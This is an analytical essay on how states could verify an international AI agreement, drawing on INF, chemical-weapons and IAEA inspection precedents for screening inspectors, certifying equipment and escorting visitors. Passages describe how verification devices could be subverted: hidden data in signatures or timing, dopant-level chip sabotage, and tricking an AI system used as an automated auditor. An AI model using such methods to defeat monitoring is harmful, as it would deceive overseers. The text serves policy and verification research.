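Researchers can give away secrets even in an honest interview, because they may have to explain a project to show that it is allowed. A dishonest interviewer could learn more through elicitation, the intelligence technique of steering a seemingly innocent conversation towards the information they want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable to it, because their field encourages open discussion and they may not realise which details are secret. Researchers would be more careful with a foreign inspector than with someone at a conference, but an inspector can insist on an answer.

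Inspectors may also have to decide whether a method is new. Scher suggests reviewing training on monitored chips to check that it uses only methods that were already known or are irrelevant to frontier AI. But inspectors could mistake an unpublished method that the host had before the agreement began for the result of banned research. To prevent this, the host would have to disclose its existing secrets or lodge a sealed record of them that inspectors could check later.

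Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct. An official in the room could stop a question about methods, but would also discourage the researcher from admitting that a secret project existed, which is the main thing the inspectors want to know. If the interview is private, the host has to trust that the inspector isn't trying to recruit the researcher.

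Encouraging whistleblowers can be hard to distinguish from recruiting spies. Scher recommends anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, strong financial incentives and possibly asylum for whistleblowers and their families. As a model he cites an American scheme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. Foreign intelligence services also offer money and a new life abroad. The difference is whether the employee reports a violation or hands over secrets, and the host may not be able to tell which happened.

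Scher also suggests placing full-time auditors inside companies that could do banned research, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Those nuclear inspectors work for the host's own government, so they are a weak precedent for admitting a rival's. An auditor who spent months in a laboratory would hear far more than someone on a short visit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets among separate teams so that few people know a complete method. At the strictest level, researchers would not know who worked on the other teams. An auditor who interviewed every team might undo this protection and could learn more than most of the staff know.

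Scher lists "security leakage" among the ways that bad actors could misuse these measures. His main remedy is to have an AI system read a company's code and experiment records and report only that it had found, say, a new training algorithm, not how the algorithm worked. He considers automated checks the best way to monitor companies that have declared themselves, but inspectors would need to know that the check ran every time and that nobody had tricked the AI doing it. He leaves working versions of his proposals, and the details of their security, to future research.

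Scher lists interviews mainly as a way to find hidden projects, which suggests that inspectors could ask a narrower set of questions. To find a secret laboratory, an inspector mostly needs to know where a researcher has worked, for whom and with how many chips. A host could agree to answer those questions and refuse any about methods, but a rival's recruiters could still learn from the answers who does what.

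## Who gets to be an inspector, and how have states screened them?

How much inspectors learn from a tour or an interview depends partly on their expertise. A technician sent to count chips may overlook a wiring diagram that a researcher from a rival laboratory would understand immediately. Several arms control treaties allowed the host to refuse particular inspectors before they arrived.

### The INF Treaty's lists of names

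Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Harahan's official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the two sides could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first year. Most were short visits to missile sites. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants for as long as 13 years to check what left through the gate, a practice called portal monitoring. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for a banned missile.

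The treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) has published, required each government to hand over three lists within a day of the treaty taking effect: inspectors for short visits, resident inspectors for the plant, and aircrew to fly the teams in. No list could hold more than 200 people, and every inspector had to be a citizen of the country that sent them. The other government then had 20 days to object.

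A host could reject a resident inspector by calling the person unacceptable. It could also reject inspectors it had already approved if they had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory, or had ever received a criminal sentence or an expulsion order from it. The host alone decided whether one of these grounds applied. The inspecting party then had to remove the person from the list and from the country immediately.

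Inspectors who passed screening had much of the legal protection that diplomats enjoy. The host could not put them on trial or read their papers, and its guards could not enter the resident inspectors' living quarters. Only the inspecting party could waive the immunity. This kept the host from stopping an inspection it disliked by arresting inspectors on a false charge. But a host that caught an inspector spying could do little more than send them home and complain. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, described the inspectors' status as somewhat below a diplomat's because customs officers could search their baggage.

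The protocol also bound inspectors to secrecy, even after they left the job, but the inspecting party could release them from this duty without the host's consent. The rule barred inspectors from telling the press what they saw, but not from telling their own government's intelligence service. A company that admitted inspectors to an AI laboratory on these terms would have no legal protection against its greatest fear, that they would pass its secrets to a rival government.

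### Eight names from the Soviet lists

The United States used its right of refusal almost immediately. In July 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* reported that American officials had struck eight people from the Soviet lists the month before because of past links to intelligence work, though not necessarily against the United States. Moscow had planned for seven of them to live at Magna. The eighth was on another list, and the United States or an ally had previously declared him unwelcome.

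Magna worried American counterintelligence officials more than any other site. One said that the Soviets had agents and listening posts on both coasts but none in the middle of the country, and "we want to keep it that way". Others pointed out that a Soviet engineer could buy equipment at a local electronics shop, modify it in his quarters and eavesdrop on the surrounding area. A resident inspector has time to do this, and guards can't enter his quarters to check. These risks probably explain why the protocol let a host reject resident inspectors so easily.

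The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and eight is a small number when each of the three Soviet lists held 200 names, even with some overlap. The figure does not show how many intelligence officers Moscow proposed or how many got in. Some American officials preferred to admit known agents and watch whom they met. Screening also depends on records. One official gave the hypothetical example of a man who had spied from the Soviet embassy in Japan and whom Japan could identify for the Americans. Screening would not have caught an engineer with a clean record if Soviet intelligence had briefed him the week before he left.

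Moscow rejected none of the roughly 450 Americans whom Washington proposed, although Harahan notes that the first American inspectors and escorts included former military attachés to the Soviet Union, who had gathered information about Soviet forces. Lajoie had been the army attaché in Moscow, and he recalled that four years earlier he would have been in serious trouble if he had come within 100 miles of the missile test site where he was now leading a team. Perhaps the Soviet government saw no point in refusing people it already knew, or expected Washington to retaliate if it did. To protect itself, the American agency had a deputy director for counterintelligence whom the head of the FBI had chosen.

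According to the protocol text at FAS, the two countries could still object to any inspector the other proposed under START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The protocol also barred each side from changing its lists more than once in 21 days and capped the number of names in each change. These limits presumably stopped either side from proposing people faster than the other could check them.

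### Refusing an international inspector

When an international organisation sends the inspectors, a state has to screen people from many countries. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and using chemical weapons, come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW sends each member state the names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and work histories of its proposed inspectors. The state has 30 days to refuse anyone, with or without a reason, and is taken to have accepted those it doesn't refuse. A refused inspector can't work on that state's territory but can still inspect other states.

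A state can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the organisation has announced an inspection, the state can't remove anyone on the team. Without that rule, a state with something to hide could wait to see who was coming and refuse the expert most likely to find it. The state must also accept enough inspectors for the organisation to rotate them. If its refusals hinder inspections, the organisation's head refers the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

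The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depends more on consent. Under its model agreement with states (text at FAS), it must get the state's consent to each inspector. Its own rules on inspectors give the state 30 days to reply and let it object at any time afterwards. If the state objects, the agency has to propose someone else. If a state refuses repeatedly, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states.

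### Iran's withdrawals

In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors at once. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors there, including people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Enrichment can turn uranium into fuel for a power station or, if taken further, material for a bomb. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted the withdrawals, but that Iran had used this right in a way that directly and severely affected the agency's work.

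Iran's foreign ministry said it excluded these inspectors in retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). It did not accuse them of spying. A state can also use the right to refuse inspectors, which exists partly to keep out spies, to put pressure on an inspectorate. Because states need not give a reason, outsiders may not be able to tell which is happening. The IAEA (2025) reported that the Board called on Iran in June 2024 to reverse the withdrawals, but the Board could not send an inspector to a country that had refused them.

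The withdrawals weakened the inspections without ending them. The agency estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a bomb. The agency's remaining inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. Less experienced inspectors can still weigh declared uranium. The missing experts might have mattered more in judging whether something was wrong with the machinery, but these figures can't show that.

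War did far more damage to inspections in Iran. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, signed an agreement on resuming inspections in September 2025 and declared it terminated in November. Further attacks began in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

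Iran's ambassador to the agency said that Iran would reconsider whether to admit inspectors it had already approved and would assess each request separately, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026). He also asked whether information from inspections could help Iran's enemies strike again. A deputy foreign minister ruled out any visit to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*.

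### Who has done the inspecting

For AI, governments would first have to decide who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for precedents in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished three kinds of inspector: officials of the rival state, staff of an organisation created by the treaty, and staff of an existing organisation. In treaties between two states, 95 per cent of the mechanisms relied on the rival's officials and 4.9 per cent on an organisation's inspectors. In treaties with more members, 47.4 per cent relied on an organisation's inspectors.

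The contrast is plausible, since mutual inspection is practical between two states but not among a hundred. But it rests on few cases. The database has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9 per cent is at most four of them. The mechanisms are also not independent examples, because the average treaty contributed three. The database records what states agreed to, not whether the inspectors did their job well or kept the host's secrets.

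Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, for a treaty with many members. It would rely mainly on remote monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong, so a host would have fewer people to screen. There is little precedent for such a body in an agreement between only the United States and China, so each would more likely send its own officials, as in the INF Treaty. The host would know whom those inspectors worked for, but everything they learned could go straight to the rival government.

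### Why screening is harder for AI

In 1988, American officials checked the Soviet lists for links to intelligence services. In an AI laboratory, an inspector with no such link could do as much harm. Lajoie said that most of the INF inspectors' work was not complicated, because missiles are large and easy to recognise. Counting chips would be similarly simple. But an inspector judging whether a training run broke a limit on research may need to read the code, and anyone able to do that could also recognise and remember an unpublished method that their own side would want.

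Few people have this skill, and many have worked for the companies that inspectors would visit or for those companies' competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate paying ordinary international salaries would struggle to hire and keep these engineers. Those who left would probably join an AI company, perhaps a competitor of one they had inspected.

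The INF Treaty offers a partial precedent for using company staff. Most of the American team at Votkinsk were civilian specialists from a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, and Moscow had to decide whether to accept them too. An AI host would have more to check, including former employers, shares in competitors and job offers. The work histories that the OPCW already sends to member states would be a reasonable starting point. Former employees of the host company are a particularly awkward case. They would make good inspectors because they would know where a hidden project might be, but they might also know which colleagues were unhappy enough to be recruited as spies.

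### What each safeguard costs in competence

Inspectors from third states would have less reason to serve either the United States or China. But the pool would be smaller, because so much frontier work takes place in those two countries, and experts from elsewhere have often studied or worked in one of them. If 300 qualified people from third states were willing to serve, and Washington and Beijing each refused 100, between 100 and 200 would be left who could work in both countries. The lower figure is more likely, since each government would probably refuse people with ties to the other. The OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors, but an AI inspectorate would also need the right mix of skills. Intelligence services could also recruit inspectors from third states.

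A host could require a cooling-off period, rejecting inspectors who had worked for a competitor in, say, the past two years. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors who met this requirement might no longer understand the newest systems. University researchers would meet it more easily, though few of them have worked on a frontier training run.

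Banning inspectors from joining an AI company afterwards would sacrifice less competence, provided that someone compensates them. If 100 inspectors each served three years, about 33 would leave each year. Paying each of them $500,000 to stay out of the industry for a year would cost about $17 million annually, or $100 million at the top salary of $3 million. Either sum is affordable next to a billion-dollar training run. A one-year ban might have been long enough to protect the methods behind GPT-4, which might have been worth stealing for about a year, but knowledge of a building's weak points stays useful for longer. The ban would also cover only jobs, so it would not stop inspectors from phoning a friend or their own government from debriefing them.

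A military officer led each of Lajoie's teams, which also included linguists, missile specialists and analysts from several government agencies. An AI team could similarly include many people who understand hardware and only one or two who understand models, and the host could restrict sensitive questions to the model experts. This would matter little for counting chips but more for judging a research project, because a lone expert may miss something or be wrong, and nobody else on the team could check.

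Teams could also mix nationalities, so that a colleague from another country might notice an inspector asking improper questions. But the colleague would also hear the answers and might pass them to their own government.

An inspector who returns often can spot changes, but also learns enough about the site and its staff to help a thief or a recruiter. Sending new people each time prevents this but spreads the host's secrets more widely. If a team of ten visits four times a year, ten people see the site if the team stays the same, and 40 see it if nobody returns. Inspectors who rotate among companies can also carry ideas from one laboratory to another. Assigning a fixed group to each company would avoid that, but the group would get to know the staff.

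Limits on service weaken an inspectorate even when they have nothing to do with spying. The OPCW caps its inspectors' service at seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it already loses expertise as a result. Iran's withdrawals had a similar effect in a single day. A host that rejected every experienced inspector as a possible spy would be left with inspectors who could not tell whether it was cheating, and its rival would have little reason to trust the results.

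An AI agreement could therefore give the host a limited veto over inspectors. The host could refuse anyone without giving a reason, but only before an inspection was announced, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. To prevent a repeat of what happened in Iran, the agreement could also require the host to keep a minimum number of approved inspectors in each specialism, such as chips, networks or model training. If the host refused a training expert, it would have to accept another before the refusal took effect. This would work only if the inspecting party could find enough training experts to offer.

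## How can a host trust the inspectors' equipment?

A host that has approved every inspector on a team still has to decide what equipment the team may bring. Inspectors might need only a torch and a list of serial numbers to count chips, but they will probably need instruments to check what the chips compute, and some of those instruments might stay in the building for years. An instrument can record far more than a person can remember, and even an honest inspector may not know everything their instrument can do.

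The host wants certification, which is assurance that a device cannot collect or send out more than the two sides agreed. The host's engineers can reach any device left in their building and could alter it to show compliance regardless of what was happening. The inspecting party therefore wants authentication, which is assurance that the readings are true and that the host has not altered the device.

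Measures that reassure one side tend to worry the other. If the host takes a device apart to look for a hidden transmitter, the inspecting party can't be sure the host reassembled it unchanged. If the inspecting party seals the case against tampering, the host can't look inside. If the host builds the device, the inspecting party has to rely on equipment made by the state it suspects. A third country could build it, but each side might suspect that the other's intelligence service had infiltrated the factory. The two sides could also design it together, but neither would know whether every part in the finished unit matched the design.

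### Rules on what inspectors could bring

For simple equipment, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly relied on lists of permitted items. The INF Treaty's inspection protocol allowed measuring devices, cameras, scales, radiation detectors and anything else both governments agreed to. In the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, they added torches and compasses. They also listed the equipment for the two missile plants by make and model, including the printers. Their later START agreement was just as detailed. The US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* allots each inspector a compass and a pocket calculator, and lists a packet of lens tissue in the camera kit.

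Under the INF rules, the host's escorts examined even listed equipment at the point of entry every time inspectors brought it in, with the inspectors watching. They checked that it could not perform functions "unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". If an escort objected to an item, the inspection team's leader could argue for it, but the host made the final decision. A rejected item went back to the plane or into locked storage, and both sides wrote down their views for their governments to review.

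When equipment for the resident inspectors was shipped as cargo, the inspecting party had to send an inventory at least ten days ahead, listing where at the plant it would install or use each major item. If the host examined a shipment at the airport, both sides sealed it afterwards and checked the seals together at the plant. For START, the US State Department's *Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* similarly allowed examination at the point of entry, at the airport near the plant or at the plant itself.

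Other rules limited what approved equipment could do. On short visits, inspectors could not use their own cameras. A Soviet or American escort took the pictures they asked for, using an instant camera that made two prints, one for each side. Resident inspectors patrolling a plant's fence could carry radios that worked on only one agreed frequency, and the host could examine the radios at any time.

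The most elaborate rules covered radiation detectors. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 travelled in similar canisters, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their neutron patterns differed. Before using a type of detector, the inspecting party had to bring in three. The host chose one to buy and had 30 days to decide whether to allow the type. The other two went into storage at the point of entry, in containers the inspecting party had locked and sealed, inside a room neither side could open alone. The host could partly dismantle these two with the inspecting party present, as long as it did not damage them, and the inspecting party could then test that they still worked. An arriving inspection team had up to four hours to check the containers and detectors for tampering.

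Letting the host choose is useful because the inspecting party can't know which unit the host will study. If one of only three units were altered, the host would choose it just a third of the time. If the inspecting party instead had to supply ten, the host could dismantle five at random and then pick, also at random, which of the rest the inspectors would use. A single altered unit would then have a 50 per cent chance of being discovered and a 10 per cent chance of ending up in use. If the inspecting party altered more units to improve its odds, discovery would become much more likely. These figures assume that the host would recognise an alteration. Inspectors can use the same method on equipment the host has built, by dismantling some of the units.

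The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host less power to refuse equipment. Inspectors may bring whatever the OPCW's staff consider necessary from a list that the member states have jointly approved, according to the annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The organisation keeps the equipment in its own custody, protects it against alteration and attaches proof of its approval. At the point of entry, the host can check that each item matches its approved description and exclude any that doesn't, but it can't reject an approved instrument simply because it dislikes it. This prevents a host with something to hide from turning away an instrument that would find it. It also means that the host has to trust the organisation's custody more than Moscow had to trust Washington's.

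### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The hardest test of these rules came at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the official American history published by FAS, which credits Soviet negotiators with proposing that American inspectors use weighing and imaging devices to tell the missiles apart. The Americans chose CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a railway wagon with a missile inside. Solid-fuel missiles contain a lot of design detail, so the Soviet government needed to be sure that the machine would show only what was needed to measure the second stage.

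The December 1989 memorandum specified in detail what the image could show. It could cover only about 3.4 metres of the missile's length. It could show strips along the top and bottom edges but nothing within 69.5 centimetres of the centre line, so the inspectors would get an outline. Each dot represented 7.2 millimetres, which was coarse, but the 20-centimetre difference between the two stages would still span about 28 dots. The Soviet side could put its own shield in front of the parts that the Americans were not supposed to see.

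The host could check these limits itself. Before each scan, Soviet staff fixed small radiation detectors to the outside of the wagon, both inside and beyond the permitted area. Both sides kept the detectors in a jointly controlled container, picked two at random to test against a known dose, and read the results after the scan. If the beam had strayed, the Americans had to erase the image with Soviet staff watching and start again. They could not switch the machine on without warning the host, which could measure the X-rays with its own instruments.

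Even so, the machine caused the worst dispute in the history of the plant inspections. The Americans installed its X-ray source in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about storing images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety, according to FAS. The American commander at the site replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised what he was doing. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls that the Soviets were also wary of how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviets wanted the machine to photograph only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions.

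On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in an inspection building. Under pressure from Defence Ministry fines for late deliveries, plant officials moved the wagon out unscanned on 9 March, and two more followed that day. Before the first wagon left, the Soviets opened the missile's canister at the Americans' request. Inspectors counted three stages, which meant the missile was an SS-25 and not a two-stage SS-20.

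U.S. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes that, by the American account, met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the memorandum allowed. Scanning began by the end of the month. Both detailed accounts of the dispute come from the American side, so they may understate how reasonable the Soviet objections were.

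The two governments had signed pages of technical limits only ten weeks earlier, and they still disagreed about whether the machine was ready. An AI agreement that left such details until after signing would probably lead to worse disputes. The inspectors at Votkinsk could also open a canister and look inside, and although they could do this only eight times a year, it kept a dispute over a machine from becoming an accusation of cheating. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a data centre, where opening a server shows nothing about what it has computed.

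### Showing only the answer

The limits on CargoScan controlled what the machine could detect. An information barrier instead lets an instrument measure something secret but shows the inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

The best-known work on this began in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency's inspectors to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed in storage. But the shape, mass and exact composition of the plutonium pieces were secret, and many of the inspectors came from countries without nuclear weapons, so an ordinary measurement would have taught them something about how to build one.

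The solution worked roughly as follows:

1. The parties agree on a few properties to check, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether it is of the grade used in weapons, and whether there is more than a certain amount.
2. Host staff put the closed container into a shielded chamber with detectors.
3. One detector measures gamma rays, whose energies show the ratio between two forms of plutonium, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. A ratio below 0.1 counts as weapons grade.
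4. Another detector counts neutrons, which come mainly from the plutonium-240 and so indicate how much of it there is.
5. A computer inside the shielding combines the two measurements. If it finds 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, there must be about 2,000 grams of plutonium-239.
6. The computer compares the results with the agreed limits, switches on a green or red light for each property and erases the measurements.

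If the agreed minimum were two kilograms, the inspectors would see a green light but would not know whether the container held slightly more than two kilograms or five.

Authentication is the weak point, because a cheating host could build a box that shows green for everything. Inspectors can test it with samples that they know should pass or fail, but the host could program the computer to behave honestly with test samples and show green whenever a secret item was inside. Because the barrier hides the data, the inspectors can't check the measurement they care about most, which is that of the secret item. They have to rely on examining the hardware and software and choosing at random which of several identical units to use.

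American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at the Los Alamos laboratory in August 2000, using a real weapon component. Russian scientists later built and demonstrated one of their own. But the three parties ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002 without using the method in an actual inspection.

Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention use something close to an information barrier. Their main instrument separates a sample into its compounds and breaks each one into fragments, whose weights form a pattern that identifies the compound. Software then searches a library for that pattern. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors can run the software in a "restricted" mode, which matches a sample only against the OPCW's own database instead of large general libraries. The software can then identify a listed chemical without naming the company's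 other products.

This protects trade secrets less completely than the plutonium system would protect a weapon design. The instrument still records the pattern of every compound, so the host also has to control what happens to the laptop. Industry also has little experience with the method. According to an undated guide for companies on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors had taken samples only a few times at plants handling the convention's second category of chemicals, many of which have civilian uses.

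### Comparing warheads without learning their design

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that an object was a genuine warhead without taking any secret measurement that a computer would then have to hide. The inspectors would start with one warhead they had good reason to believe was real, perhaps because they had picked it at random from a deployed missile, and then test whether other objects matched it.

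The number of neutrons that pass through an object depends on what is inside, and detectors on the far side record how many arrive at each point. Ordinarily, these counts would produce a picture of the design. Under the proposal, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count equal to an agreed total minus the number of neutrons the host expects it to record from a real warhead.

Suppose the agreed total for each detector is 5,000 neutrons. Behind a thick part of the warhead, where the host expects 500 neutrons to arrive, it loads the detector with a count of 4,500 before the test. Behind a thin part, where it expects 4,000, it loads 1,000. After the test, every detector reads about 5,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If the object is a fake that lets 1,200 neutrons through the thick part, the detector there reads about 5,700. Random variation at this level is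 only about 70, so the fake stands out.

A host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspectors choose which set goes behind the known warhead and which goes behind the object under test. The host has an even chance of guessing right each time, so after five rounds its chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32. The detectors can work without electronics, showing neutrons as visible bubbles, so neither side has to trust a chip.

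The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. Two years later, a team including Glaser and Goldston tested the method in the laboratory on arrangements of small metal cubes. Nobody has used it on a real warhead in an inspection. The method also needs a trusted original to compare against. A host could not easily provide one for AI, because every training run is different, while warheads of the same type are supposed to be identical.

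### Taps, power sensors and checking computers

Inspectors at an AI facility would want other instruments. The table sets out what each side would have to worry about.

| Device | What it does | What the host fears | What the inspecting party fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensor | Measures the electricity that a rack or hall draws | It reads fast enough to reveal what the chips are computing | The host supplies some chips from another line |
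| Network tap | Copies traffic between machines | It stores or sends out weights and code | The host routes some traffic around it |
| Checking computer | Repeats a sample of the declared work | It keeps the weights or hides data in its answers | The host alters it to approve everything |

A power sensor is probably the easiest to certify because it needs to produce so little data. One two-byte reading a minute is less than three kilobytes a day. Fast readings could reveal encryption keys, so the host could fit its own filter between the cable and the sensor to smooth out rapid changes, much as the Soviets could put a shield in front of CargoScan. A filter has few parts, so the inspectors could check that it only smoothed the signal.

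A network tap is much harder to limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, proposes taps that would log random samples of the data going into and out of the chips. The best place to watch is the link between a chip and its memory or neighbouring chips, but installing a tap there would be very difficult. Connections between servers are easier to tap, because their specifications are more open and they carry about 100 gigabytes a second rather than terabytes, but a tap there misses data that stays inside a server.

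Even a relatively slow link, at 100 gigabytes per second, would carry a terabyte of model weights past a network tap in ten seconds. If the tap kept only a millionth of the traffic, it would still store 100 kilobytes per second, enough for a good deal of code. Sampling therefore can't protect the host's secrets on its own. The logs also have to stay in the building, with something like an information barrier between them and the inspectors.

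A checking computer needs that barrier even more, because it may hold the weights. Even if it sent out only its verdict, a rigged computer could hide data in that short message. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this in the late 1970s while studying an arms control problem. The United States was considering sensors that would let the Soviet Union confirm how many of 1,000 missile silos were occupied, without learning which. The sensors would sign their messages with a code to prevent forgery. Simmons found that the signatures could carry hidden data, and that ten bits would be enough to identify a silo.

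The same trick would work on a computer used in AI inspections. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each message, and the inspecting party could program the computer to pick numbers that carry secret data. With a common type of signature, a single signed "yes" could carry a 32-byte encryption key. The host could prevent this by insisting on a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. The host would also need to control when each message left, because a rigged computer could encode data in its delays.

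### Why a chip is harder to certify than a radiation detector

A radiation detector has one function, which an engineer can work out by examining a sample. A computer's function depends on its software, so a host that certifies one must also make sure that nobody changes the software afterward. A maliciously designed chip could also work correctly in every test until it received an input known only to its designer.

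The host can't easily check the equipment by looking inside. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed in 2019 to build an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has a few thousand transistors, large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and its designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors. To examine one, a laboratory would have to strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with a design that Nvidia keeps secret. This destroys the chip, so the host would still have to rely on random selection for confidence in the one it installed.

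Some alterations would not show up even then. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to parts of a chip to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers have shown that changing the dopants in a few transistors can sabotage a chip without adding a circuit or altering the visible layout. In one example, they weakened a processor's random number generator in a way that its self-test did not detect. An attacker would then need only about four billion guesses to break a key that should have been impossible to guess.

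Inspectors also need to confirm that the device in the rack is still the one they approved. A printed serial number is easy to copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that prove their identity with a secret key, or with tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce, and rates them as highly feasible within one to three years. It rates chips that destroy themselves if someone opens their casing as moderately feasible within one to five years. Both ratings are estimates rather than results from working devices. Self-destruction would reassure inspectors, but a host might not want it in its own AI chips, because a false alarm could ruin expensive hardware.

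### Should each side trust only its own chips?

Neither government is likely to trust a chip that the other made, but the host and the inspecting party could each use their own computer, built from chips they trust, to examine identical copies of the data. Long-distance data already travels as light through glass fibres, and a passive optical splitter can divide that light between two fibres, one for each computer. The splitter has no electronics and can't change the signal, so both sides can examine the device fully. The two computers could also exchange messages as light, so that neither side's electronics touched the other's. A complete checking system would need much more than this.

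This approach would let each government rely only on its own suppliers. It would not need the maker's secret designs, and work could start with existing parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an alternative that uses chips both sides have secured. Checking that such a chip ran the declared program may require both sides to trust the compiler as well as the hardware. The compiler translates the code people write into instructions for the chip.

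The arrangement would still require certification, because the inspecting party's computer would be in the host's building with the host's secrets in its memory, and the host would know little about the chips inside. The host could contain the computer by putting it in a shielded room with no cable out except the one carrying its verdicts. But the inspecting party would then have to leave its computer in a room the host controlled, with only seals and cameras to protect it.

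Different chips also give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Rounding errors already complicate checks on a single type of chip, and they would be larger if a Chinese processor were repeating work done on an American one. Each side would have to tolerate some mismatch, which could conceal cheating. If the two computers disagreed by more than that, each government would naturally believe its own, and the agreement would need some other way to decide who was right. China would be at a disadvantage in one respect, because the best AI chips are American designs and a checking computer that was too slow could test only a small sample of the work.

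During repairs, the host's need to prevent leaks would conflict with the inspectors' need to detect tampering. Under the INF rules, when a stored radiation detector broke and nobody had tampered with its container, the inspecting party took it home and told the host what had gone wrong. No host could let an inspection computer leave after it had held model weights. The host would insist on destroying the memory on site, and perhaps the whole machine. The inspecting party would then lose its best chance of finding out whether the host had caused the fault.

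## How much can escorts and restricted access protect?

A host that doubts the inspectors and their equipment still controls the building, including which doors to open, what to cover and who escorts the visitors. The United States and the Soviet Union relied heavily on this control at Magna and Votkinsk, where each let the other's inspectors live near a missile plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention later set out general rules for limiting what inspectors see while still answering their questions.

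### Living beside the missile plants

The resident inspectors could watch each plant's exits day and night and patrol its boundary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, but they had no right to go inside.

The Americans put up a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres of the Magna factory, which was still making other rocket motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week. Any that could hold a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by a single road, where Soviet inspectors checked the load with a measuring tape and a rod. At Votkinsk, the Americans patrolled a 4.7-kilometre boundary. They always worked in pairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, and Soviet escorts and interpreters were present whenever they measured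 anything.

Much of the protection came from rules about size. The inspectors could not search a vehicle too small to hold a banned missile, and on short visits to missile bases they could look only inside rooms and containers large enough to hold one. Desks and filing cabinets were therefore off limits without anyone having to argue about them.

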